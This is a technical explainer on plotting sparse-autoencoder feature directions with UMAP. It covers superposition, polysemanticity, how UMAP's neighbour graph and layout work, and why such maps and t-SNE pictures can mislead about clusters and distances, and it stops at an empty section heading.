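# UMAP maps of learned feature directions: what they show and where they mislead

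## Feature directions, superposition and polysemanticity

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Many researchers break a network's internal state into thousands of "features", each meant to represent one recognisable thing in the input, such as Arabic script or a stock legal phrase. Each feature has a direction, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody can take in thousands of these lists by eye, so researchers often plot them in two dimensions, usually with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). UMAP places each direction as a dot in the plane and is designed to keep neighbouring directions close together. The researchers then look for clusters, gaps and outliers.

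The conclusions readers can draw from a UMAP map depend on what each dot represents and on what superposition and polysemanticity mean. Much of the literature treats these two terms as nearly the same thing.

### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a 512-neuron layer of a small transformer (the standard language-model design). Each token's activation vector in that layer is a point in a 512-dimensional space, with one coordinate per neuron.

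The hypothesis behind the maps is that features correspond to directions in activation space, which may or may not line up with neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives each feature *i* a direction $W_i$. If several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. The strengths can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input, but the activation vector must be linear in the strengths.

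Chris Olah, a co-author of that paper, later separated two claims that he thought the definition had combined (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2024). The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second, which Olah considered much deeper, is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A feature could fill a curve or surface and still add and scale properly. Such a feature is hard to show on a UMAP map, which gives each learned direction one dot and has no symbol for a curve.

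The second claim has also been challenged. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations, steers the model towards a different task at each of four lengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately and grants that some directions may be truly linear. The experiments therefore show that one direction can carry several meanings, but not how often this happens among the directions people usually plot. The finding is still relevant to these maps because they discard vector length.

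### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the feature directions in advance. To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activation vectors out of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, with an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of length $n$ and $m$ features, the encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

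and the decoder computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each row of $W_e$ is one feature's encoder vector, and it works as a detector. The SAE takes its inner product with the shifted input, adds a bias from $\mathbf{b}_e$, and the ReLU function sets any negative result to zero. What remains is the feature's activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$. The decoder then adds up the decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises the average over the data of

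$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the vector. The second grows with the total activation, so it pushes most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. The decoder vectors must have length one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the second term without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) trained SAEs on classifiers that detect suicidal ideation. To prevent this, they instead multiplied each activation in the second term by the length of its decoder vector, and rescaled the vectors to length one afterwards.

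The full set of decoder vectors is called the dictionary. It usually has more members than the space has dimensions, so many different combinations of activations could reproduce the same vector. Training narrows the choice by favoring combinations with few active features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, so a dictionary eight times larger than the layer is not in itself evidence that the network uses eight times as many features as it has neurons.

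The dictionary is also incomplete. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the 4,096-feature reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, so whatever accounts for the other 21% doesn't appear on a map of these features.

### What one dot stands for

Each dot is one decoder vector, scaled to length one. Ghanadian and colleagues state that their points are learned features, not input texts, which is easy to forget when the dots carry topic labels. The inner product $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$ of two unit vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, so pairs of vectors differ only in their angle.

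A feature's encoder vector determines what activates it, while its decoder vector describes what it adds to the reconstruction once it is active. The two can differ a good deal. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing binary data as text: one fires mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary characters. Their decoder vectors are close together, but their encoder vectors are further apart, which helps the SAE distinguish the three cases.

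Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, reported a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, which is an angle of 60 degrees. He also found that more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction but different decoder vectors, and 95% of them fired together on one input. A map of encoder vectors would show them as a single dense clump, but a map of decoder vectors might not.

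The map also doesn't show how often a feature fires. Of the 4,096 features in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on less than one token in a million. All 460 have a decoder vector of length one, and a map of the whole dictionary shows them with dots as large as the rest.

The team's Arabic-script feature is fairly clean, but only 81% of the tokens that activate it are in Arabic script. The share is 25% among its weakest activations and 98% among its strongest. The team had to run text through the model and count tokens to learn this.

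### Superposition and interference

A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than $n$ features in it must let some of their directions overlap. This is called superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' formal test, a representation is in superposition if $W^TW$ has no inverse, where $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The entries of $W^TW$ are the inner products between all pairs of directions. With $m$ features, $W^TW$ is an $m \times m$ matrix whose rank is at most $n$, so it has no inverse when $m > n$.

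The off-diagonal entries are the interference. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength $a$, so the activation vector is $a\mathbf{d}_1$. A later layer that estimates feature 2 by projecting onto $\mathbf{d}_2$ gets $a(\mathbf{d}_1 \cdot \mathbf{d}_2)$. If the cosine is 0.1 and the strength is 5, the estimate is 0.5 even though feature 2 is inactive.

Networks can tolerate overlap between feature directions because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so the overlaps can be small. Sparse features are also seldom active at the same time, and a ReLU can set a small false reading to zero.

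Notice that the definition concerns a whole set of directions. It says nothing about which inputs set off any particular unit.

### Polysemanticity

A unit, such as a neuron or an SAE feature, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to one. In the small model studied by Bricken and colleagues, one neuron fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. You can see this by looking at the inputs that activate the neuron.

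Superposition can make neurons polysemantic, because if there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues point out that we should also expect polysemantic neurons whenever features don't line up with individual neurons. For example, suppose two neurons represent two features with directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The directions are perpendicular, so there is no interference and no superposition, but the first neuron's activation increases with both features.

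Bricken and colleagues have a neater case, with a single neuron. Four features A, B, C and D are equally common, never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. The neuron is either on or off. If it fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time, and for the other three quarters it must spread its bets evenly over three tokens. Its average loss (cross-entropy, the usual training measure for language models) is

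$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8 .$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose between, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. But the neuron's single dimension holds only one bit, "A or B", so nothing downstream can tell from it which of the two features was present.

The team observed this in trained models before they built the toy model. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. The argument depends on cross-entropy loss. Under squared error, which SAEs use, the clean and mixed solutions can have equal loss, so this particular pressure may not apply to SAE features.

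A feature can also be in superposition and still be monosemantic, and the whole SAE programme depends on this. The Arabic-script direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and it belongs to a dictionary far too large for its members to be mutually perpendicular. Yet its strong activations are almost all on Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues do not claim that every feature is this specific, and they suspect that some polysemanticity remains in the weak activations.

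### How polysemantic are neurons?

In 2023, neurons seemed hopelessly polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* reported a blind test in which one author scored neurons and SAE features for interpretability, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not guess what it stood for, while the median SAE feature scored 12. The sample was small (412 ranges of activation from 162 units), but the large gap helped turn the field towards learned dictionaries.

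Several results from 2026 point the other way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published that October, went much further. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this account, much of what looks like a random mixture comes from neurons extending to related patterns. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

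Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the image model that the classic examples come from. Changing the architecture, while keeping the model's size and training data the same, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few specialised sub-networks, raises the loss by only 2.9%.

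In reply to that last number, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same loss budget to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results concern how many neurons a reader would have to follow and do not test the 90% claim.

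In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John".

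We can't compare the 1% directly with the median score of 0, because the two studies used different models and tested different things. Still, neurons in large current models seem much easier to interpret than the 2023 result led people to expect. The share that are monosemantic depends on whether you judge a neuron by its inputs or its outputs, and on how weak an activation you still count. It matters more for the maps that we can no longer treat polysemanticity as a sign of superposition.

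### Two inferences from a map

One main conclusion researchers draw from maps of decoder vectors is that features near each other on the map are related in meaning. Bricken and colleagues plotted three dictionaries together, saw clusters for base64 and for Arabic script, and took this as confirmation that "similar features have small angles between their dictionary vectors". They also had a reason to expect this, since features that push the model towards similar predictions should add similar vectors. Inferring a small angle in the original space from closeness on the map depends on how UMAP places the points, and inferring a shared meaning from that small angle depends on what the features do when the model runs.

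The other conclusion is that features scattered across the map are polysemantic. Ghanadian and colleagues look at whether features tied to the same psychological topic sit close together, and read dispersal as a hint of "stronger superposition and polysemantic encoding". This inference is much weaker. A topic such as immigration could scatter because the model has one clean feature for visa paperwork and another for homesickness, and checking this would require looking at their activations on real text. The inference to superposition is also doubtful, because features interfere to the extent that their directions overlap, and nearly perpendicular directions hardly overlap. Bricken and colleagues read their maps the opposite way, taking tight clusters of similar features to be where the model packs its features in the closest superposition.

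## How UMAP turns feature directions into a picture

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives the method from topology and category theory, but also gives a simpler description of what the program computes. UMAP first links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space and gives every link a weight. It then draws each point as a dot in the plane and moves the dots until linked ones lie close together.

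*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) uses this division to work out why a picture lacks expected clusters. If the neighbour graph doesn't separate two groups, no layout can restore the separation. If the graph separates them but the picture doesn't, the layout lost the separation. Among UMAP's settings, the metric and n_neighbors change the graph, while min_dist and the starting positions change only the layout. The seed, which fixes the program's random choices, also mostly affects the layout.

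### Building the neighbour graph

UMAP needs a metric, meaning a rule for how far apart two points are. For directions the natural choice is cosine distance,

$$\delta_{ij} = 1 - \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j ,$$

which is 0 for two identical directions, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. For each decoder vector, UMAP finds the $k$ nearest others, where $k$ is the setting n_neighbors (15 by default). It uses a fast approximate search, which can miss a few.

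Next it computes two numbers for each vector $i$. The first, $\rho_i$, is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The second, $\sigma_i$, is a scale that sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. The weight of the link from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ is

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ \delta_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

and UMAP searches for the $\sigma_i$ at which the weights of the $k$ links add up to $\log_2 k$. Every vector outside the $k$ nearest gets a weight of zero.

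McInnes and colleagues give each point its own scale because they assume that the points lie evenly over some curved surface. The method therefore treats apparently crowded and sparse regions as having different local units of length, and corrects for the difference. Subtracting $\rho_i$ ensures that every point has at least one link of full weight, so no point is cut off. They chose $\log_2 k$ purely by experiment.

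The weight $a$ from $i$ to $j$ usually differs from the weight $b$ from $j$ to $i$, so UMAP combines them into $v_{ij} = a + b - ab$. If you treat $a$ and $b$ as the probabilities that two independent links exist, $v_{ij}$ is the probability that at least one of the links exists.

### One feature worked by hand

Suppose n_neighbors is 4, and feature A has neighbours B, C, D and E with cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The nearest is B, at a distance of 0.1, so $\rho = 0.1$. The weights must add up to $\log_2 4 = 2$. Writing $x$ for $e^{-0.1/\sigma}$, this means

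$$1 + x + x^2 + x^3 = 2,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.544$ and $\sigma \approx 0.164$.

| Neighbour of A | Cosine similarity | Distance | Distance minus $\rho$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.544 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.296 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.161 |

A fifth feature with a cosine of 0.59 gets zero weight from A, although it's almost as close to A as E is. The weights also depend only on the relative sizes of the numbers in the fourth column, since halving them all would halve $\sigma$.

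UMAP then combines the weights from the two directions of each link. If C sits in a crowded region and has four neighbours closer than A, the weight from C to A is zero and the final weight is 0.544. If the weight from C to A is 0.3, the final weight is $0.544 + 0.3 - 0.163 = 0.681$. The link between A and B keeps its weight of 1 whatever the weight $b$ from B to A, because $1 + b - b = 1$.

The published code differs slightly from the formula because it counts each point as its own first neighbour, as Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) point out in *On UMAP's true loss function*. With n_neighbors at 4, A therefore has only three real neighbours, B, C and D, and E is no longer included. The three weights still add up to 2, so the equation becomes $1 + x + x^2 = 2$ and the weights are 1, 0.618 and 0.382. At the default n_neighbors of 15, counting the point itself makes little difference.

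### What the metric and n_neighbors change

UMAP uses Euclidean distance by default. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly $2\delta_{ij}$, so Euclidean and cosine distance pick the same neighbours in the same order. In the example, the Euclidean weights would be 1, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19. A researcher who has normalised the decoder vectors can therefore keep the default and lose almost nothing. The picture can change a lot if similarity is based on something other than angle, such as how often two features fire together, because the neighbours are then different.

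*MAPLE* (Huang, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) notes that pairwise distances in high dimensions tend to become nearly equal, which makes the list of neighbours sensitive to noise. Dictionaries of feature directions seem vulnerable to this, since most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. If a feature's tenth neighbour has a cosine of 0.11 and its fiftieth has 0.10, a slightly different training run could easily swap them, and the layout step cannot correct errors in the list.

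The n_neighbors setting controls the scale of the structure that the graph captures. Small values keep fine detail but tend to split the graph into many small, separate pieces. Larger values show the broad arrangement but average away the detail. McInnes and colleagues show the danger of small values using points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, which have no real clusters. At low settings the map still shows structure, which they compare to seeing constellations among the stars.

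Large values of n_neighbors are a problem for small families of features. Bricken and colleagues' three base64 features have only two relatives each. With n_neighbors at 15, each has 14 links, because the code counts a feature as its own neighbour, so at least 12 links go to features outside the family. Van der Hoorn and colleagues note that in labelled data, too, a larger neighbourhood makes a point more likely to be linked to points with other labels.

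Some properties of the graph are less sensitive to n_neighbors. Every point links to the same number of others, but the number of links it receives varies, so some points become hubs. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) ranked the points of two standard image datasets with PageRank, which scores a point highly if well-connected points link to it. As n_neighbors went from 5 to 100, the rankings kept a correlation of about 0.95. This suggests that which points are central depends little on n_neighbors, but the test didn't examine where UMAP draws them.

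### Laying out the graph

UMAP gives each point a starting position in the plane and then adjusts it. To compare the picture with the graph, it converts the distance between two dots, at $\mathbf{y}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$, into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,\|\mathbf{y}_i - \mathbf{y}_j\|^{2b}} .$$

UMAP fits $a$ and $b$ so that the curve stays close to 1 up to a distance of min_dist and then falls. (These are not the $a$ and $b$ of the link weights above.) At the usual min_dist of 0.1, $a$ is about 1.58 and $b$ about 0.90, so two dots one unit apart have a similarity of 0.39, and two dots five units apart have a similarity of 0.03.

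Raising min_dist spreads out the dots within each clump, which makes them easier to tell apart. McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter". UMAP fixes the neighbours before it uses min_dist, so a clump may look tighter on one map than on another only because min_dist was lower.

The stated aim is to make the similarities in the plane match the weights in the graph. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy,

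$$\sum_{i \neq j} \left[ v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}} \right].$$

The first term is large when two linked dots lie far apart, so reducing it pulls them together. The second is large when two unlinked dots lie close together, so reducing it pushes them apart.

A dictionary of 4,096 features has about 8.4 million pairs, and nearly all of them are unlinked. Computing every repulsion would be slow, so UMAP computes only a random sample of them. It goes through the links repeatedly, picking each with a probability equal to its weight, and pulls the two linked dots together. After each pull, it picks a few dots at random (five by default) and pushes one of the linked dots away from them. It treats these random dots as non-neighbours, which in a large dataset they almost always are. These movements shrink towards zero over the run.

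### The loss UMAP really minimises

For several years most accounts of UMAP took the cross-entropy at face value. Damrich and Hamprecht worked out what the sampling does on average and found that it minimises something else. The attraction has the intended strength, but the repulsion is far too weak. If $s_i$ is the total weight of point $i$'s links, $m$ the number of random dots per pull and $n$ the number of points, the repulsion between $i$ and $j$ has a weight of

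$$\frac{(s_i + s_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where the stated loss has $1 - v_{ij}$. On a dataset of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, the intended weight averaged 0.9999, while the largest effective weight was 0.0043.

This changes what the layout aims for. The best similarity in the plane for a pair is no longer $v_{ij}$ but

$$w^*_{ij} = \frac{v_{ij}}{v_{ij} + (s_i+s_j)m/2n} ,$$

which is 0 for unlinked pairs and close to 1 for all linked ones. Take the worked example again, in a dictionary of 4,096 features. Each $s$ is about 2, so the extra term in the denominator is about 0.0024. The targets for B, C, D and E come out at 0.998, 0.996, 0.992 and 0.985. Under the stated loss, the ideal distance from A to E would be about 1.95 units. Under the effective loss it's about 0.07. A cosine of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.9 now call for practically the same thing, which is to put the two dots on top of each other.

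Damrich and Hamprecht tested this in two ways. First, they sampled 1,000 points from a flat ring, which is already two-dimensional and needs no reduction, and started UMAP from its original layout. UMAP still squeezed the width of the ring almost to a line. Second, they took the worm data and inverted the weights, so that each cell had the strongest link to the furthest of its neighbours and the weakest link to the nearest. The map looked much the same, or, they thought, perhaps slightly better. So for large datasets, the weights matter much less than which points are linked as neighbours.

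The effect depends on the number of points. In a dictionary of only 512 features, with n_neighbors at 15, the extra term is about 0.04, and a link with a weight of 0.161 has a target of 0.81. A map of a small dictionary therefore keeps some of the gradation that is lost in a map of a large dictionary.

The weak repulsion seems to be a lucky accident. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that the stated loss produces too much repulsion when actually used. Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that UMAP works well because the sampling happens to balance total attraction and total repulsion.

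Islam and Fleischer found in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) that the shape of the attractive force controls how clusters form, how far they contract, and how sensitive they are to the starting positions. Modifying the forces produced more consistent clusters from random starts.

The order of the updates also matters. UMAP moves a dot immediately after each pull or push, so later steps start from positions that earlier ones have changed. In *ibUMAP*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead computed all the forces from a single snapshot and then moved every dot at once. On all 59 datasets they tried, this change lowered a standard measure of how well local neighbourhoods are preserved, even with the same graph and starting positions. A UMAP picture therefore depends partly on how the program schedules its steps, which is not part of any formula for the loss.

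### Where the dots start

By default, UMAP starts from a spectral layout, also called Laplacian eigenmaps. It builds a matrix from the link weights and uses some of the matrix's eigenvectors as coordinates, which gives strongly linked points similar positions. UMAP adds a little random noise to this rough map before adjusting the dots.

Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization Is Critical for Preserving Global Data Structure in Both t-SNE and UMAP*, showed how much the final picture depends on this starting layout. They were responding to a claim by Becht and colleagues that UMAP preserves the large-scale arrangement of data better than t-SNE, an older method of the same family. That comparison had started UMAP from the spectral layout but t-SNE from random positions. When Kobak and Linderman ran UMAP on 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle, the spectral start produced a circle,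 while a random start produced a tangled web with several tears.

They then repeated the original comparison on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. With the spectral start, the correlation between original distances and distances on the UMAP map was 0.70, 0.57 and 0.30. With a random start, it was 0.41, 0.38 and 0.14. For t-SNE, the correlations were 0.59, 0.66 and 0.28 with an informed start, and 0.32, 0.36 and 0.18 with a random one. Neither algorithm had a clear advantage when the starts were comparable. Both mostly move close neighbours together and roughly preserve the broad arrangement they start from.

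Poor starting positions can also create a gap that isn't in the data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) reran UMAP on immune cells from human blood with random starting positions. The natural killer cells split into two groups on opposite sides of a cluster of other cells, even though the two groups shared many neighbours. On a map of features, two islands of Arabic-script features could likewise be one family that the layout split, so it's worth checking which starting positions a published map used.

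An informed start might add structure of its own, but *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) argues that a random start is worse for t-SNE, because the arrangement of clusters then often depends on the seed. I find no similar defence when the graph has broken into disconnected pieces, which small values of n_neighbors make more likely. No link joins the pieces, so the graph doesn't determine where they should lie relative to one another.

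### The seed and the stability of single points

*GhostUMAP2* (Jung, Fujiwara and Jo, 2025) lists three sources of randomness in UMAP's layout: the starting positions, the randomly chosen dots used for repulsion, and parallel processing, in which several processor cores update the same coordinates in an unpredictable order. The paper aims to identify which dots would have landed elsewhere in another run.

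One way to test a point's stability is to give it several "ghosts". Each ghost has the same vector in the original space, but starts from a slightly different place on the map and is repelled by a different random sample of points. The real points push and pull the ghosts, but the ghosts don't affect the real points, so the map doesn't change. A point is $(r,d)$-stable if ghosts that start within a radius $r$ of its initial position end up within a radius $d$ of its final position. In one example, a handwritten digit that could be a 0 or a 2 lands in the cluster of zeros, but some of its ghosts land among the twos, an ambiguity that the ordinary map doesn't show.

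The method can drop points that look stable early on, which cuts its running time by up to 60% while still finding about 90% of the unstable points. It suits feature maps, where people often pick out one point and discuss its surroundings. But it measures only instability, so it misses points that land in the same misleading place every time.

To measure how UMAP's randomness affects clusters, Chen and colleagues ran it five times without a fixed seed on 56,962 cells. They then grouped the dots with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves other points unassigned. The maps looked alike, with a median correlation of 0.94 between the distances on one map and those on another. Yet a median of 21% of the cells changed assignment between runs, and the number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45, so a cluster count from a single map is a weak result. Their own variant of UMAP produced nearly identical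 maps, with a correlation of 0.999, but 22% of assignments still changed. Some of the instability must therefore come from HDBSCAN's sensitivity to tiny shifts.

Fixing the seed made all five runs identical. It also raised UMAP's median running time from 15 to 49 seconds, because UMAP can't run in parallel with a fixed seed. A fixed seed lets other people reproduce a map, but the layout still depends on which seed was chosen. To see which clusters are robust, a researcher has to vary the seed and compare the maps.

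### How PCA, t-SNE and PaCMAP differ

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and plots each point's projection onto the two. Each axis is a specific direction in activation space. Projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two dots far apart on a PCA plot are also far apart in the original space. Dots close together may still differ in the dimensions the plot leaves out. On a UMAP plot, the axes need not correspond to directions in activation space, and dots far apart may be close together in the original space.

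PCA is also easier to analyse. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedOR*, contrast its well-understood solution with the losses of UMAP and t-SNE, which have many local minima. They also note that UMAP and t-SNE can break up regions that are connected in the data. In the worm data, the seam cells spread out in two dimensions on Damrich and Hamprecht's PCA plot, but UMAP squeezes them nearly to a line.

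PCA can leave out most of the variance in feature directions. If a dictionary's directions spread evenly through a 512-dimensional space, the best two axes capture only about 0.4% (2/512) of the variance, and the plot is a shapeless blob. This loss is the main reason to use UMAP for feature directions. McInnes and colleagues themselves recommend PCA or another linear method when the meaning of the axes is essential.

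Like UMAP, t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together, but it normalises its similarities over the whole dataset. Kobak and Linderman found that the most striking visible difference is that UMAP draws denser clusters with more white space between them. Multiplying t-SNE's attraction by a constant produces pictures very similar to UMAP's, so the amount of white space depends on the balance of forces as well as on the data. PaCMAP, a more recent method, chooses its pairs more deliberately. *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives its loss as proportional to $D/(D+10)$ for a pair of neighbours and to $1/(D+1)$ for a pair of distant points, where $D$ is one plus the squared distance in the plane. Early in the run, PaCMAP also uses pairs of intermediate distance, which help to set the broad arrangement. UMAP has no such pairs and relies on its starting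 layout to set the broad arrangement.

### What the loss rewards, and what it leaves out

UMAP's loss is lower when a map places each feature close to the features on its list of neighbours. For an unlinked pair, the loss depends only on the distance between the two dots, not on their original cosine. UMAP therefore treats an unlinked pair with a cosine of 0.3 the same as one with a cosine of 0.

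Repulsion also fades quickly with distance. Before multiplying by the small weight that Damrich and Hamprecht calculated, an unlinked pair adds about 1.16 to the loss at half a unit apart and 0.035 at five units. Moving the pair from ten units apart to twenty lowers the loss by only 0.007. Once two clusters have separated, the width of the gap between them therefore barely affects the loss, and it depends heavily on the starting layout.

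UMAP's loss also doesn't measure the size or density of a cluster. Each point has its own distance scale, so a crowded family of features and a loose one can have the same weights. Huang and colleagues report that UMAP usually spreads dense regions out too much and draws sparse ones in too tightly. A variant called DensMAP adds a density term to the loss.

The map's axes have no meaning. The loss depends only on distances between dots, so rotating or flipping the map doesn't change the loss. If the base64 features are at the top left of one map and the bottom right of another, that alone is not evidence that the two dictionaries differ.

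UMAP's loss rewards keeping neighbours together, but the map preserves only some of them because a plane has too little room for them all. Across 66 datasets, Chen and colleagues found that a widely used GPU version of UMAP kept a median of about 36% of each point's 15 nearest neighbours among its 15 nearest dots on the map. Computing the cosine between two features' directions shows whether features that sit side by side on a map are actually close.

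## Why the picture cannot show how far apart directions are

Before UMAP weights a point's links to its neighbours, it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from each link's distance and rescales the result. Both steps remove distance information that the layout can't restore, so a map can look the same whether neighbouring feature directions overlap heavily or hardly at all.

The most complete analysis of this problem concerns t-SNE. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that one can infer almost nothing from a t-SNE picture about how well separated the original clusters were. They then ran UMAP on some of the same data.

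### Different data, the same t-SNE picture

For each point $i$, t-SNE turns distances into affinities:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

t-SNE chooses $\sigma_i$ so that each point has roughly a set number of effective neighbours, called the perplexity. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of each affinity and every term of its denominator by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. The affinities don't change, and neither do the possible pictures, because t-SNE's loss depends on the data only through the affinities. Multiplying every distance by a constant also makes no difference, because $\sigma_i$ grows or shrinks to match.

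With enough dimensions, we can always add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance. We give each point its own new coordinate, which is $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and zero for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, and each adds $C/2$ to their squared distance. As $C$ grows, the points approach a regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Every pair of points in it is equally far apart, so there are no clusters.

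To measure what gets lost, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. For one point it is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} ,$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the rest of the point's own cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 when there is no separation. Suppose all the distances within clusters are 1 and all those between clusters are 3, which gives a score of 0.67. After adding 100 to every squared distance, the distances are 10.05 and 10.44 and the score is 0.04. The possible t-SNE pictures are exactly the same.

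Their first theorem generalises this example. Given any clustered dataset and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's and that produces the same set of t-SNE pictures at every perplexity. Even a picture with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score as close to zero as you like.

They also built an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each with 50 coordinates. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and computed a set of points with the resulting distances. The distances in the impostor are nearly uniform, but the t-SNE pictures of the real dataset and the impostor are almost impossible to tell apart. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbour. The picture is still a fair guide to which cells are closest to each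 other, but it doesn't show how much closer they are.

### Nearly equal distances, any picture

Bergam and colleagues also proved a second theorem, which shows that nearly identical datasets can produce very different pictures. For any two pictures that t-SNE can produce for the same number of points, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances agree, pair by pair, to within any tolerance you choose. The proof uses the same trick of pushing both datasets towards a regular simplex, which makes them almost identical without changing either picture.

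In one demonstration using 200 points that were all the same distance apart (a regular simplex), changes of at most 1% to the squared distances gave strikingly different t-SNE pictures, some with clear groups.

The theorem may sound stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, a dataset "produces" a picture if the picture is a stationary point of the loss, where the forces on each dot balance. The program might settle on another arrangement. Second, Bergam and colleagues designed the 1% changes to produce particular pictures, and there is no reason to expect random errors of the same size to do so.

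### UMAP on the same data

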